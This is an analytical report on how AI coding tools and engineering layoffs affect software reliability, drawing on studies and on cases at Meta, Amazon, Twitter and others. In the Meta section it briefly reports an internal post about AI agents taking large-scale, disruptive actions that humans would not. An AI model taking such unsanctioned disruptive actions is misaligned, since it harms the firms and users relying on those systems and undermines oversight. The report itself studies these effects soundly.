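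When a firm cuts staff, it may lose the only engineers who understand parts of its old systems. If only one engineer understands part of a payroll program, cutting a fifth of the engineers at random gives a 20% chance of losing that person. If two understand it, the chance of losing both is about 4%, so a firm with 100 parts that two engineers each understand would expect to lose all its knowledge of about four of them. Managers can lower the risk by choosing carefully whom to keep, if they know who understands each part.

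Smaller teams need less coordination. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people who may need to keep each other informed, while a team of eight contains 28. A ten-person team that spends much of its week in meetings could therefore lose two members and less than a fifth of its output, even without AI. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) presents an extreme example, a case study of one person directing several AI agents on existing systems in a regulated business. It notes that most earlier research covers individual developers on new projects. A single case cannot show how often this arrangement would work, or whether work could continue if the developer were ill.

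### How long the results last

Trials of AI tools can be out of date by the time managers read them. The Microsoft experiment began before ChatGPT's release, and METR's 2025 trial used models that are now several generations old. The company experiments tested only tools that completed code or answered questions. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) states that this is true of every earlier productivity study it reviews, which is slightly too strong because METR's developers could also use Cursor's agent.

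In METR's pilot, moving from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 cut the time needed on the task by 45%. That is more than twice the 18% reduction that METR estimated from using AI at all among its returning developers in late 2025, though the tasks were too different for an exact comparison. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of new models are becoming harder to measure. The 19% slowdown is therefore no reason to expect a slowdown today, and the large AI-assisted rewrites of 2026 make one unlikely for at least some kinds of work.

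Older findings about people may stay valid longer than those about the tools. Developers in 2025 misjudged their own speed, and a better model would not obviously help them judge it more accurately. A better model could ease the shortage of reviewers by making fewer mistakes or reviewing code itself, but it could also worsen the shortage by producing more code than the remaining engineers can read.

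No published trial appears to have randomly assigned firms to investor pressure or layoffs. The closest case arose by accident, when a large layoff affected 42% of the participants in another Copilot experiment at Accenture and left too little data on who had used the tool. A rough estimate of Copilot's effect on pull requests was −39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, which is compatible with a large fall or a moderate rise. This estimate compares participants who had access to Copilot with those who did not, so it does not measure the effect of the layoff.

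A private equity fund that owned 30 software companies could run a better test by randomly choosing the order in which the companies had to meet a new staffing target, much as the electronics company did with its invitations to use Copilot. The fund would need to track change failure rates and incident repair times for a year or more at every company, including those still waiting for their target.

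## What code and failure records show

Trials of AI coding tools usually last a few months at most and rarely involve software that customers depend on. Records from working projects cover longer periods, and some include failures after release. But nobody chose at random which projects would adopt AI or lose engineers.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. They found the adopters by searching GitHub for the configuration files that developers write to guide Cursor. They dated adoption by the first such file, which for most projects appeared between August 2024 and March 2025. The comparison projects used the same programming languages and had similar activity in the preceding months.

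The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other over the same period:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose an automatic checker finds an average of 100 possible faults per project in January, both in projects that later adopt Cursor and in projects that don't. By July, the average is 150 among the adopters and 115 among the others. Comparing the adopters only with their own past would attribute all 50 extra possible faults to Cursor. But 15 of those would probably have appeared anyway, so the estimated effect is 35.

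The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed at the same pace without Cursor. Nobody can observe that directly, but the groups' trends did not clearly differ in the months before adoption. Because projects adopted Cursor at different times, He and colleagues fitted a model to projects that had not yet adopted it and used the model to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor.

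| | Average effect after adoption | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3%, not clearly above zero | +55% in the first month, +15% in the second, then no clear gain |
| Lines of code added | +29% | Three to five times as many in the first month, no clear gain after the second |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | Throughout the six months after adoption |
| Code complexity | +42% | Throughout the six months after adoption |
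| Share of duplicated code | +7%, not clearly above zero | No clear effect |

Static analysis automatically checks code without running it. It flags possible bugs, security holes and untidy code, though some of its warnings are false alarms. The complexity score estimates how hard the code is for a person to follow.

Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. In a second analysis that adjusted for project size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Code written with Cursor therefore showed little sign of having more detectable faults per line, but it does seem to have been harder to read.

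The second analysis also linked higher complexity to slower work later, but that link is too weak to explain why the gain in speed disappeared so soon. Complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel it. He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped. The gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration. A company that requires its engineers to keep using AI might therefore keep more of the gain. It might also accumulate complexity faster, since warnings and complexity increased more in projects that used Cursor heavily.

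Cursor may not have caused all of the early burst. A developer who plans to build a large feature in March has a good reason to install a new tool then, and matching projects on their past activity cannot account for such plans.

The typical project was also far smaller than a commercial product, and half of the adopters had three contributors or fewer. Code review at a company might catch needless complexity before it spreads. The tools date from before mid-2025. None of the outcomes is a failure that a customer would notice, so the study is evidence about technical debt more than about reliability.

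### What happens to agents' code later

Newer studies follow code that AI agents wrote with less human involvement. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) examined code that projects accepted between May 2025 and May 2026. Agents' code did not need more maintenance overall than human code, but more of the maintenance was repair. The rates of corrective changes and bug fixes were 46% and 45% higher, respectively. When agents wrote a larger share of a project's code in one month, the project tended to need more corrective work the next month, including work by human developers. Projects differed widely, however.

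More repairs could mean that agents' code contains more faults. They could also mean that teams with agents fix small bugs that other teams would have left alone, because each fix now takes little effort. A record of failures that reached customers would help distinguish these explanations.

Studies disagree about whether agents' code survives unchanged as long as human code. According to *Will It Survive?* (2026), Xia and Miller followed code in 182 projects and found that agents' lines disappeared at 1.11 times the rate of human lines, a difference that could be due to chance. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites another study in which human lines outlasted those of every agent. The same paper shows that the result depends on choices such as which files researchers count and whether they compare code within each project or across projects.

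The second of those choices can make agents' code look less durable than human code even when authorship has no effect. Suppose that within six months, developers change 40% of all lines in new projects and 10% in old ones, no matter who wrote them. If 80% of agents' lines but only 20% of human lines are in new projects, developers will change 34% of agents' lines, more than twice the human share of 16%. Long survival is also not always a good sign, since developers may leave code alone because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

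The choice of agent may matter as much as the decision to use one. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people on the same projects, and followed the accepted ones for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from each other than from the people, so switching to a cheaper agent could make a firm's code better or worse.

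### DORA on speed and failed releases

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software workers about how quickly and safely their teams release changes. Its latest annual report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), draws on nearly 5,000 responses from June and July 2025. DORA measures two things:

- Throughput combines how long a finished change takes to reach customers, how often the team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release.
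- Instability combines the change failure rate with the rework rate, which is the share of releases that a team had not planned but made because of an incident.

In 2024, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to TechTarget. By 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. DORA reported the 2025 effects in standard deviations instead of percentages, so the two years' figures can't be compared to determine whether the stability problem grew or shrank.

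The newest DORA publication, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), uses the same survey. It reports that, among the ten outcomes studied, AI's estimated effect was largest on people's own effectiveness and second largest on instability. All the effects were modest, at roughly a fifth of a standard deviation or less.

*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) attributes the pattern to the volume of changes, which exposes weak testing and slow feedback later in the process. That is plausible, but a survey taken at one time cannot establish it. Investor pressure could produce the same pattern without AI causing any failures. If a company under pressure tells its engineers to use more AI and gives them less time to test, its staff will report more AI use and more failed releases.

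The answers are also the respondents' own estimates. RedMonk, an analyst firm that has Google as a client, questions in *DORA 2025* (2025) whether developers can judge how well their whole team or product is doing. Respondents who used more AI reported both better code and more instability. Each change may have been tidier while teams released more than their systems could handle, or developers may have overrated their code, as those in METR's 2025 trial overrated their speed. The instability finding is more credible than the favourable ones because it runs against Google's interest in selling AI tools.

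DORA's 2026 publication includes a sample calculation of the cost of instability. A firm makes 50 releases a year, and each failure takes four hours to repair at a cost of $100,000 an hour. After adopting AI, it makes 56 releases a year, and its change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%.

- Before: 50 × 5% × 4 × $100,000 = $1m a year
- After: 56 × 6% × 4 × $100,000 = $1.344m a year

About $120,000 of the extra $344,000 comes from more releases, and the rest from the higher failure rate. DORA assumed the rise from 5% to 6% and did not measure it. InfoQ (2026) notes that DORA does not present the extra cost as a reason to delay adopting AI, since its model also includes much larger gains elsewhere.

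A firm of this size could not tell whether its failure rate had risen as DORA assumes. At 50 releases a year, it would expect two or three failures, and a difference of one could easily be chance. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, it would need about 8,000 releases before the change and 8,000 after it. Managers who cut staff and then see no clear change in the failure rate may have too few releases to detect one.

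DORA expects the instability to be temporary, lasting while firms learn to check AI's output and adapt their testing. Its survey found the instability in both 2024 and 2025, so firms had not recovered by then. DORA also strongly recommends against using AI to reduce headcount, because cuts damage morale and lose knowledge of the company's systems. In its calculation, DORA counts the time AI saves as avoided hiring, not as layoffs. The recommendation is advice rather than a survey result, and a company that sells AI tools may prefer that customers not associate them with layoffs.

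### Figures from firms that sell analytics

Companies that sell software for monitoring engineering teams publish larger numbers. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives the following changes linked to AI, from records of its customers' work:

| | 2025 figures | 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +21% | +34% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16% |
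| Median time in code review | +91% | +441% |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |
| Incidents per pull request | Not measured | +243% |

Such records don't rely on memory, and the results point in the same direction as DORA's survey. But Faros sells a product for finding bottlenecks, so it benefits when managers worry about them, and its customers may have bought the product because they had unusual trouble with reviews. The gain in merged pull requests fell from 98% to 16% while the gain in completed tasks rose, which suggests that the sample or the way developers divide their work changed between the two years, so the apparent trend in the other rows is hard to trust.

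If a developer merges 16% more pull requests and each is 3.4 times as likely to cause an incident, incidents per developer rise about fourfold. Such a large increase would be hard to reconcile with the modest effect in DORA's survey, unless failures had become much more common since mid-2025 or Faros's customers were far from typical.

DX, which also sells engineering analytics, gives a milder account. Code became easier to maintain, but engineers' confidence in their changes fell. Change failure rates became more volatile, and many organisations moved three percentage points above or below a benchmark of 4%. DX thinks AI has amplified this volatility but did not create it. Chance alone produces a good deal of it. A team with a true failure rate of 4% and 100 releases in a quarter will typically record a rate about two points higher or lower, whatever tools it uses.

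### When engineers leave

Research on lost staff predates AI coding tools. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011) summarises a 2010 study by Audris Mockus of a large software project at Avaya, a maker of business telephone systems. Mockus tested whether changes in the organisation around a piece of code predicted defects that customers later reported. Recent departures were associated with a higher probability of such defects, but the arrival of newcomers was not, perhaps because managers gave them simple tasks at first. Technical complexity was the strongest predictor, but the organisational measures explained more than 20% of the variation in how prone the code was to faults.

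In *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) later applied Mockus's model to Google's Chrome browser as closely as they could and found the opposite. After they adjusted for the number of people who shared each part of the code, both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects after release.

Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing, and layoffs were common, while Chrome's team was growing rapidly. A growing team may have someone ready to take over when a colleague leaves, whereas a layoff removes many people at once and leaves the rest anxious. The example firm is more like Avaya. But two projects cannot show that layoffs explain the difference, particularly since Donadelli and colleagues analysed whole folders of code and Mockus analysed single files.

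Departures can do harm because engineers know things they never wrote down. *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research in which people who inherited abandoned code worked more slowly and made more mistakes. Suppose a payroll program skips its overtime rule for one group of night workers because of an old union agreement, and only the engineer who wrote that code knows why. After she leaves, a colleague may take the exception for a mistake and remove it. The reviewer doesn't know about the agreement either and approves the change, and the tests pass because none covers that group.

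Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, tested whether facts about the people behind the code could predict failures in Microsoft's Windows Vista. The system had 3,404 binaries, which are the compiled files that make up a program, built from more than 50 million lines of code. For each binary they recorded eight measures, including:

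- how many current employees had worked on it
- how many people who had worked on it had since left Microsoft
- how often engineers had edited it
- how far the work was concentrated in one part of the organisation.

Researchers fitted a model to a random two thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the rest were prone to failure in the first six months after release. They repeated this with 50 random splits. About 86% of the binaries the model marked as failure-prone actually were, and it found 84% of all the failure-prone ones. For a model based on the amount of changed code, these figures were 79% and 80%. For one based on test coverage, the share of the code that tests run, they were 84% and only 54%.

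This result shows that the measures predict failures, but not that they cause them. A binary may attract many engineers because it is already failing. Nagappan and colleagues also combined all eight measures in one model and gave no separate estimate for departures.

The researchers treated both a large number of current engineers and a large number of former ones as risks, because every extra person who edits a binary needs to coordinate with the others. Their reasoning therefore does not imply that larger teams are always safer. A firm might reduce failures if it gave each part of its product to fewer people and kept those who knew it best. There may be few such people, since each older Vista binary had an average of 31 engineers, but only two of them had worked on the same binary for Windows Server 2003, an earlier version of the system.

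### More code for fewer reviewers

AI adoption and job cuts can strain the same engineers, because those who remain have to review the code that AI tools produce. If the volume of code doubles while the number of reviewers falls by a fifth, each reviewer has 2.5 times as much code to review.

Suppose the example firm's 300 engineers each review two changes a week and spend an hour on each. After the cut, 240 engineers have twice as many changes to review in total, or five each a week. If they still have two hours a week for reviewing, each change gets 24 minutes. The table is based on the assumptions that one change in 20 contains a serious fault, that an hour's review catches 60% of these faults and a 24-minute review 40%, and that every change is released separately.

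| Each week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 600 | 1,200 |
| Changes with a serious fault | 30 | 60 |
| Faults that reviewers catch | 18 | 24 |
| Faults that reach customers | 12 | 36 |
| Change failure rate | 2% | 3% |

Three times as many faults reach customers, although the change failure rate rises by only one percentage point, so an owner who watches only the rate would underestimate the harm. With fewer engineers, each handles an average of 3.75 times as many failures and has less time for review.

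The catch rates are invented, and in practice automated tests would stop some of the faults that reviewers miss. Most firms have probably not doubled their code output, though InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes one that did. If pull requests rose by 26%, as in the Copilot experiments, the load on each reviewer would rise by 58%.

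### Whether AI can do the checking

AI can also review code, write tests and produce documentation, so human work need not grow as fast as the code does. In the example, AI would have to do 60% of the reviewing to bring each engineer back to two one-hour reviews a week. Alternatively, AI could check every change first. If it caught two thirds of the faults and people caught 40% of the rest, 12 faults a week would reach customers, the same number as before the cut.

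That calculation holds only if people are as good at finding the faults AI misses as at finding others. If those faults are the subtle ones, people might catch only 20% of them, and 16 faults a week would get through. An AI reviewer may also overlook the same problems as the AI that wrote the code, especially if both are the same model. But it can read every line at any hour without tiring, unlike an engineer with five reviews waiting.

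A company can strengthen its checks as its volume of code rises. Spotify did so, according to InfoQ, by changing its testing and monitoring, expanding its capacity to reverse bad releases, and automating more of its maintenance. Reversing a release quickly limits the damage from a fault that everybody missed, so these changes can help even if AI reviewers are worse than people. But engineers have to build and run these systems, and they may be among the first to lose their jobs if managers see their work as overhead.

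Agents also repair some of their own mistakes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* cites a finding that most follow-up fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent. If that holds at software firms, the extra repairs that other researchers found may take less of people's time than one would expect from the 46% figure. But even an easy repair can come too late, for example after a fault has caused thousands of workers to be paid the wrong wage.

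There is much less direct evidence on AI code review than on AI coding. DORA and He et al. measured the effect of adopting AI in general, not of using it to review code. Their data also end in the summer of 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. The instability in DORA's survey is therefore a reason for a firm to test its AI reviewer before relying on it, but not to assume that it will fail. A firm could, for instance, plant known faults in old code and count how many the reviewer finds.

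Missing knowledge is a harder problem for AI. An agent can describe what the payroll program's overtime code does, but it cannot recover the union agreement behind it if nobody recorded it. If the reason appears in an old message or bug report, an agent with access to those records might find it faster than a new employee. Firms could reduce the risk by asking engineers to write down the reasons for such decisions well before any layoff, since people who have just lost their jobs have little reason to help.

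The benefit also depends on the system the team works on. In a foreword to DORA's 2025 report, Gene Kim describes a pilot at Adidas. Teams that could independently test and release their own part of the software reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%, while teams tied to central business systems with slow feedback gained little or nothing. Teams at an AI-native start-up are more likely to resemble the first group, while teams working on an old payroll product with many interdependent parts are closer to the second.

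None of these studies followed firms that adopted AI and laid off engineers at the same time. Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms has records on both AI and employment, but it examined whether AI changed the number of jobs, not whether losing engineers made AI-written code fail more often. Adding the separate effects together could misstate the combined harm. The harm could be larger than the sum if reviewers had been keeping faults in AI-written code from reaching customers, or smaller if AI helped the remaining engineers understand the code their colleagues left behind.

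## What happened at particular companies

Studies of share prices, payrolls and code each cover one part of how investor pressure affects software. A single company's history can show all the parts together, though nobody can know how the company would have fared under a different plan.

### Meta's plan to become AI-native

Meta began with a small pilot in 2025. According to TechSpot, the product executive Ime Archibong set up five teams, each with two or three engineers and a designer. The teams used AI tools to build prototypes in four-week sprints instead of following six-month plans. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* recounts that other executives travelled to Asia that year and admired how AI start-ups there organised their staff.

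In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg and his senior managers turned these ideas into a company-wide plan called Project OT, for Organisation Transformation. Reuters revealed the details in August. Stan (2026) notes in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that the reporter, Katie Paul, used scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and interviewed more than 20 people.

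According to *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (Tina, 2026), one planning document defined "AI native" to mean that AI agents and the tools they use would work with one another, routine processes would run automatically, and Meta would design new products around AI from the start. The definition also included selling AI agents to other companies, which Meta began doing in June.

Managers at Meta worked through scenarios that shrank many teams by as much as 60%. Some employees would move to new units and others would lose their jobs, in one wave in May and another in November. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* reports that a human-resources executive expected cuts at least as large as those of three years earlier, when Meta shed about 25% of its staff. "Pods" of three to five people, all titled "builder", would replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists. At least 11 units had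 adopted pods by June.

Meta's public account changed over the year. In March, after Reuters reported that Meta might lay off 20% or more of its staff, a spokesperson told Roytburg (2026) that this was "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches". In August the company confirmed Project OT's existence and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priority work. It also confirmed the 60% scenarios, but said they covered only some teams and always allowed for reassigning people instead of dismissing them. Meta said it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce.

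### The layoffs and transfers in May

On 20 May Meta laid off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce. It was moving another 7,000 to AI projects, according to a source quoted in Michigan Public's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). Many of the transferred engineers went to a unit of about 6,500 people that produces training data for AI models. Orosz estimated in June that 4,000 to 5,000 of them were software engineers, out of roughly 25,000 at Meta. In a typical assignment, an engineer invents a programming task for a model, writes tests that check the answer, then reads the model's code and comments on it.

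A transfer has much the same effect as a layoff on the product an engineer leaves behind. The main difference is that the company can undo a transfer, as Meta did when it later let some engineers return to their old teams.

Estimates of the teams' staff losses vary. TechSpot reports that headcount in some engineering units had fallen by up to 30% by the end of May, counting layoffs and transfers. Orosz wrote in June that core teams had lost 30% to 50% of their engineers to AI training alone, but in September gave a lower figure of 20% to 30%, on top of the 10% layoff. The September figure is closer to TechSpot's. Even a 30% loss is larger than the example firm's 20% cut.

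Meta may have been more exposed to such losses than most companies. Orosz had found in 2022 that its engineers wrote fewer automated tests and less documentation than engineers at other large technology firms. Meta relied more on an advanced system for releasing changes gradually and on its engineers' knowledge, which a company loses when experienced people leave. Its limited testing, however, predates Project OT by years.

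### Code, features and incidents at Meta

Four figures from inside Meta compare its engineering work with a year earlier.

| What Meta measured | Change from a year earlier | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal software platforms and infrastructure | +220% | Post by Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, in early June |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% | The same post |
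| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | Internal posts |
| Time employees spent resolving those incidents | +70% | Internal posts |

Meta declined to comment on the incident figures. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, concludes that counting code changes is the wrong way to measure productivity, because the extra work moves into review, checking and repair. That is a sensible reading of the gap between 220% more code and 36% more features, but not all of the gap is waste. Many infrastructure changes keep a service running or make it cheaper without giving users anything new. Meta's rankings of employees by AI use also gave engineers a reason to produce code that nobody needed.

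Incidents at Meta rose by 40% over the year, and features by 36%. If both figures cover the same products, which is uncertain, Meta had about 3% more incidents per feature than a year earlier (1.40 / 1.36 = 1.03). Incidents per code change fell by more than half. Users, however, notice the total number of failures rather than either ratio.

Each incident also took about 21% more staff time, since 1.70 / 1.40 = 1.21. The failures may have been more serious, or the people handling them may have known the code less well. The extra work would take up a larger share of a smaller team's time. If incidents used to take 5% of a team's hours, a 70% rise would bring that to 8.5%. If the team then lost 30% of its people, incidents would take about 12% of the remaining hours.

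The timing suggests that AI-written code caused trouble before the layoffs could have. In March, infrastructure teams warned of reliability problems from the growth in AI-generated code. A post in April described AI agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Bosworth published his figures only about two weeks after the layoff, so most of the growth in code probably came before it. It is less clear which months the incident figures cover, and some of those incidents may have followed the transfers, which Orosz says began in late April.

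Some accounts overstate the link between AI and the incidents. Tina writes that the agents' disruptive actions led to the 40% rise. TechSpot, however, presents the warning about agents and the incident count as separate internal posts, so it is unclear how many of the incidents involved an agent.

### The Instagram password resets

The failure that users noticed most was in Instagram's AI-assisted support tool. People locked out of their accounts could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system did not check whether the email address belonged to the account. An attacker could have the link sent to any address, choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on a second login step. Attackers took over several well-known accounts, including the Obama White House's dormant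 account.

A filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 20,225. Meta considers this an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of the resets, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. The attacks began around 17 April. Meta discovered them on 31 May and switched off the tool the same day.

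Meta blamed a bug in a separate part of the code and said the AI tool had worked as intended. But people at Meta told Orosz that the faulty change resembled many others that AI had written and only another AI had reviewed. They also said that Instagram's trust and safety team, which would normally watch for such attacks, had lost about half its staff to layoffs and AI training. Meta did not discuss staffing or the origin of the faulty code in its letter.

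The dates rule out part of the insiders' explanation. Attackers were already using the bug on 17 April, before the transfers that Orosz describes and a month before the layoffs. Neither the transfers nor the layoffs can have caused the bug, though careless review could have. The loss of staff might still explain why the attacks went unnoticed for 44 days.

A simple automated test would probably have caught the bug. It only had to request a reset with the wrong email address and check that the system refused. It is unknown whether somebody skipped that test because of a deadline, a shortage of people or an oversight. Only the first two would connect the failure to pressure from above.

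Meta also had large outages before these changes, including one in 2021 when a configuration error took down all its services for about seven hours. But managers seem to have decided that some of the cuts went too far. Orosz heard that several infrastructure and security teams in Britain, where the law required a consultation period, learned they would keep engineers they had expected to lose.

### Who wanted the plan, and why it stopped

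On the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round. Reuters could not establish why. Employees were openly protesting by then, partly because Meta had started recording their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents. The share of staff with a favourable view of the company fell from 74% to 55% in an internal survey. Internal data also suggested that agents were producing smaller gains than executives had hoped, and some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its spending on AI.

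Cornelißen writes that Meta recognised the problem in its own figures and cancelled the second wave in time. Stan also attributes the cancellation to disappointing technology. Zuckerberg told employees in July that agents had not "accelerated" as quickly as he expected, but that was two months later. After the layoffs he had stressed the need to give staff more stability, which is equally consistent with the revolt having led to the cancellation. The incident figures could have played no part in the decision.

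Investors' role in starting the plan is equally hard to establish. Other shareholders can sell their shares, but Zuckerberg's extra votes prevent them from forcing him to cut staff. Meta acknowledged that Project OT was partly meant to cut costs, but it was also reporting record revenue and profit.

The savings look small beside Meta's spending on AI. If each of the 8,000 lost jobs cost $400,000 a year, the layoff would save $3.2bn a year. Meta plans to spend at least $130bn on AI infrastructure in 2026, about 40 times as much. It also meant to spend part of the savings on large pay packages for its best AI engineers, so that part would not have improved its profit margin. Shareholders might still welcome a layoff as a sign of discipline. Yet Zuckerberg could cancel half the plan in one evening, which suggests he was acting more on his own idea of how an AI company should work than on orders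 from investors.

### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's retail site had several outages in early March 2026. One lasted about six hours and left customers unable to complete purchases or see their account details, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*. Amazon blamed a software release.

An Amazon briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one affected many systems or customers. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and referred to uses of AI that still lacked established safeguards. Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon may have found the reference was wrong or wanted to avoid embarrassment.

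The newspaper also reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve any change made with AI. Amazon denied introducing such a requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* describes a wider 90-day programme, but this is a partisan blog and weaker evidence than the newspaper's documents.

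A rule like that would be hard to combine with staff cuts. Suppose two senior engineers approve the work of eight colleagues, who each make five changes a week with AI. At 15 minutes a change, approval takes ten hours a week, or five hours for each senior engineer. If one of the two leaves, the other has to spend ten hours a week on approvals or check each change less carefully.

Amazon disputes most of the story. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems should have stopped one team's mistake from spreading so far. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, argues that this distinction is hard to take seriously.

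Both sides have a point. The same wiki page could have misled an engineer who read it without an agent's help, and better safeguards would have contained the error whatever its source. But a person who opened the page might have noticed how old it was, while an agent can present the same information as current advice. By Amazon's account, poor documentation, an AI tool and a missing safeguard together caused one outage.

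A similar dispute had arisen a few weeks earlier over Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro had caused disruptions there in December 2025. Amazon, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, acknowledged one disruption, which affected a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions. It blamed an employee for setting access permissions wrongly. According to GeekWire, Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and said no customer had asked about the disruption. Amazon called the report of a second event at AWS "entirely false".

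Amazon's job cuts came before the March outages, but nothing else connects them. The company laid off thousands of people in late 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, citing efficiency and company culture. It also planned to raise its capital spending from $131bn to $200bn. Blaming the cuts for the outages would require evidence that the affected systems had lost the people who maintained them. The leaked briefing note, as reported, concerns the use of AI and not a shortage of staff.

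### Canva's cuts after problems with AI

Canva, which makes online design software, announced its first job cuts in November 2026. It told staff that 1,271 people, or 22% of the workforce, would have to change roles, relocate or leave. The Information's *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems* links the cuts to Canva's difficulties introducing AI. A co-founder instead spoke of removing layers of management and overlapping responsibilities.

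If The Information is right, Canva's trouble with AI came before its job cuts, the reverse of the order critics usually describe. A company may cut jobs because a product disappointed customers and revenue fell short, and without the dates this can look like the sequence critics describe. The 22% figure is an upper limit on the layoffs, since it includes people who will keep a job at Canva. It is too soon to know how the change will affect the software.

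### Twitter before coding agents

Twitter made deep staff cuts without AI agents to take over the work. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 for $44bn, including about $13bn of debt that Twitter had to service. He dismissed about half the staff within days, and many others resigned. In April 2023 Musk told the BBC that the workforce had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. Those figures included sales staff and content moderators as well as engineers.

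The service became less reliable for a time, though it avoided the collapse that many former employees had expected. The New York Times reported at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022, using counts from the monitoring group NetBlocks. If outages occurred at random at the 2022 rate, there would be about a 3% chance of at least one month with four or more in the four months since the takeover, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The probability for any single month is less than 1%, but that figure is less fair because the newspaper wrote about February because it was a bad month.

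In March 2023 a change to the system that supplies Twitter's data to other programs broke links and images across the site. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that a single engineer had been working on the project. Musk blamed brittle code he had inherited. Both could be true, because brittle code does the most damage when few people understand it. Twitter was also changing its products quickly and closing a data centre to save money, so the number of engineers was not the only change.

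The owner's role in the cuts is much clearer at Twitter than at Meta or Amazon. Musk was both the main investor and the manager, and he ordered the cuts himself. If Twitter could keep a large service running with a fifth of its staff in 2023, a firm that does the same in 2026 does not necessarily owe its success to coding agents. That firm may have employed more people than it needed, as Jensen's theory would predict.

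### Two large rewrites by very small teams

The best evidence that AI lets a few engineers do the work of many comes from rewrites of existing programs. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to translate about 535,000 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. One engineer supervised Claude.

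Nobody could have reviewed that much code by hand in the time. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need more than 1,300 hours to read 535,000 lines, or about eight months of full-time work. The checking has to be automated. A rewrite suits automated checking well because the old program defines the correct output. Engineers can run both versions on the same input and compare the results, and they can reuse the old program's tests. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory errors that Zig's would accept.

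GitHub used AI to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months to build. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

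The saving is large under almost any assumption. Five engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost $1.5m over 18 months. One engineer for three and a half months costs about $58,000, and the AI bill brings the total to about $178,000, not counting the supporting team's time. The AI bill averaged about $34,000 a month, more than ten times the $3,000 that Uber allows an engineer who uses two coding tools. A company that caps AI spending tightly might therefore miss the projects where AI saves the most.

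As far as the two accounts show, neither rewrite was a response to a margin target or a layoff. The rewrites are evidence that a very small team can finish a large engineering project, which weakens the argument that fewer engineers must mean worse software. They provide much less evidence about the years afterwards, when somebody still has to respond if the new version fails at night and may be reading some of its code for the first time. Both projects are also too recent to have a full year's record of defects.

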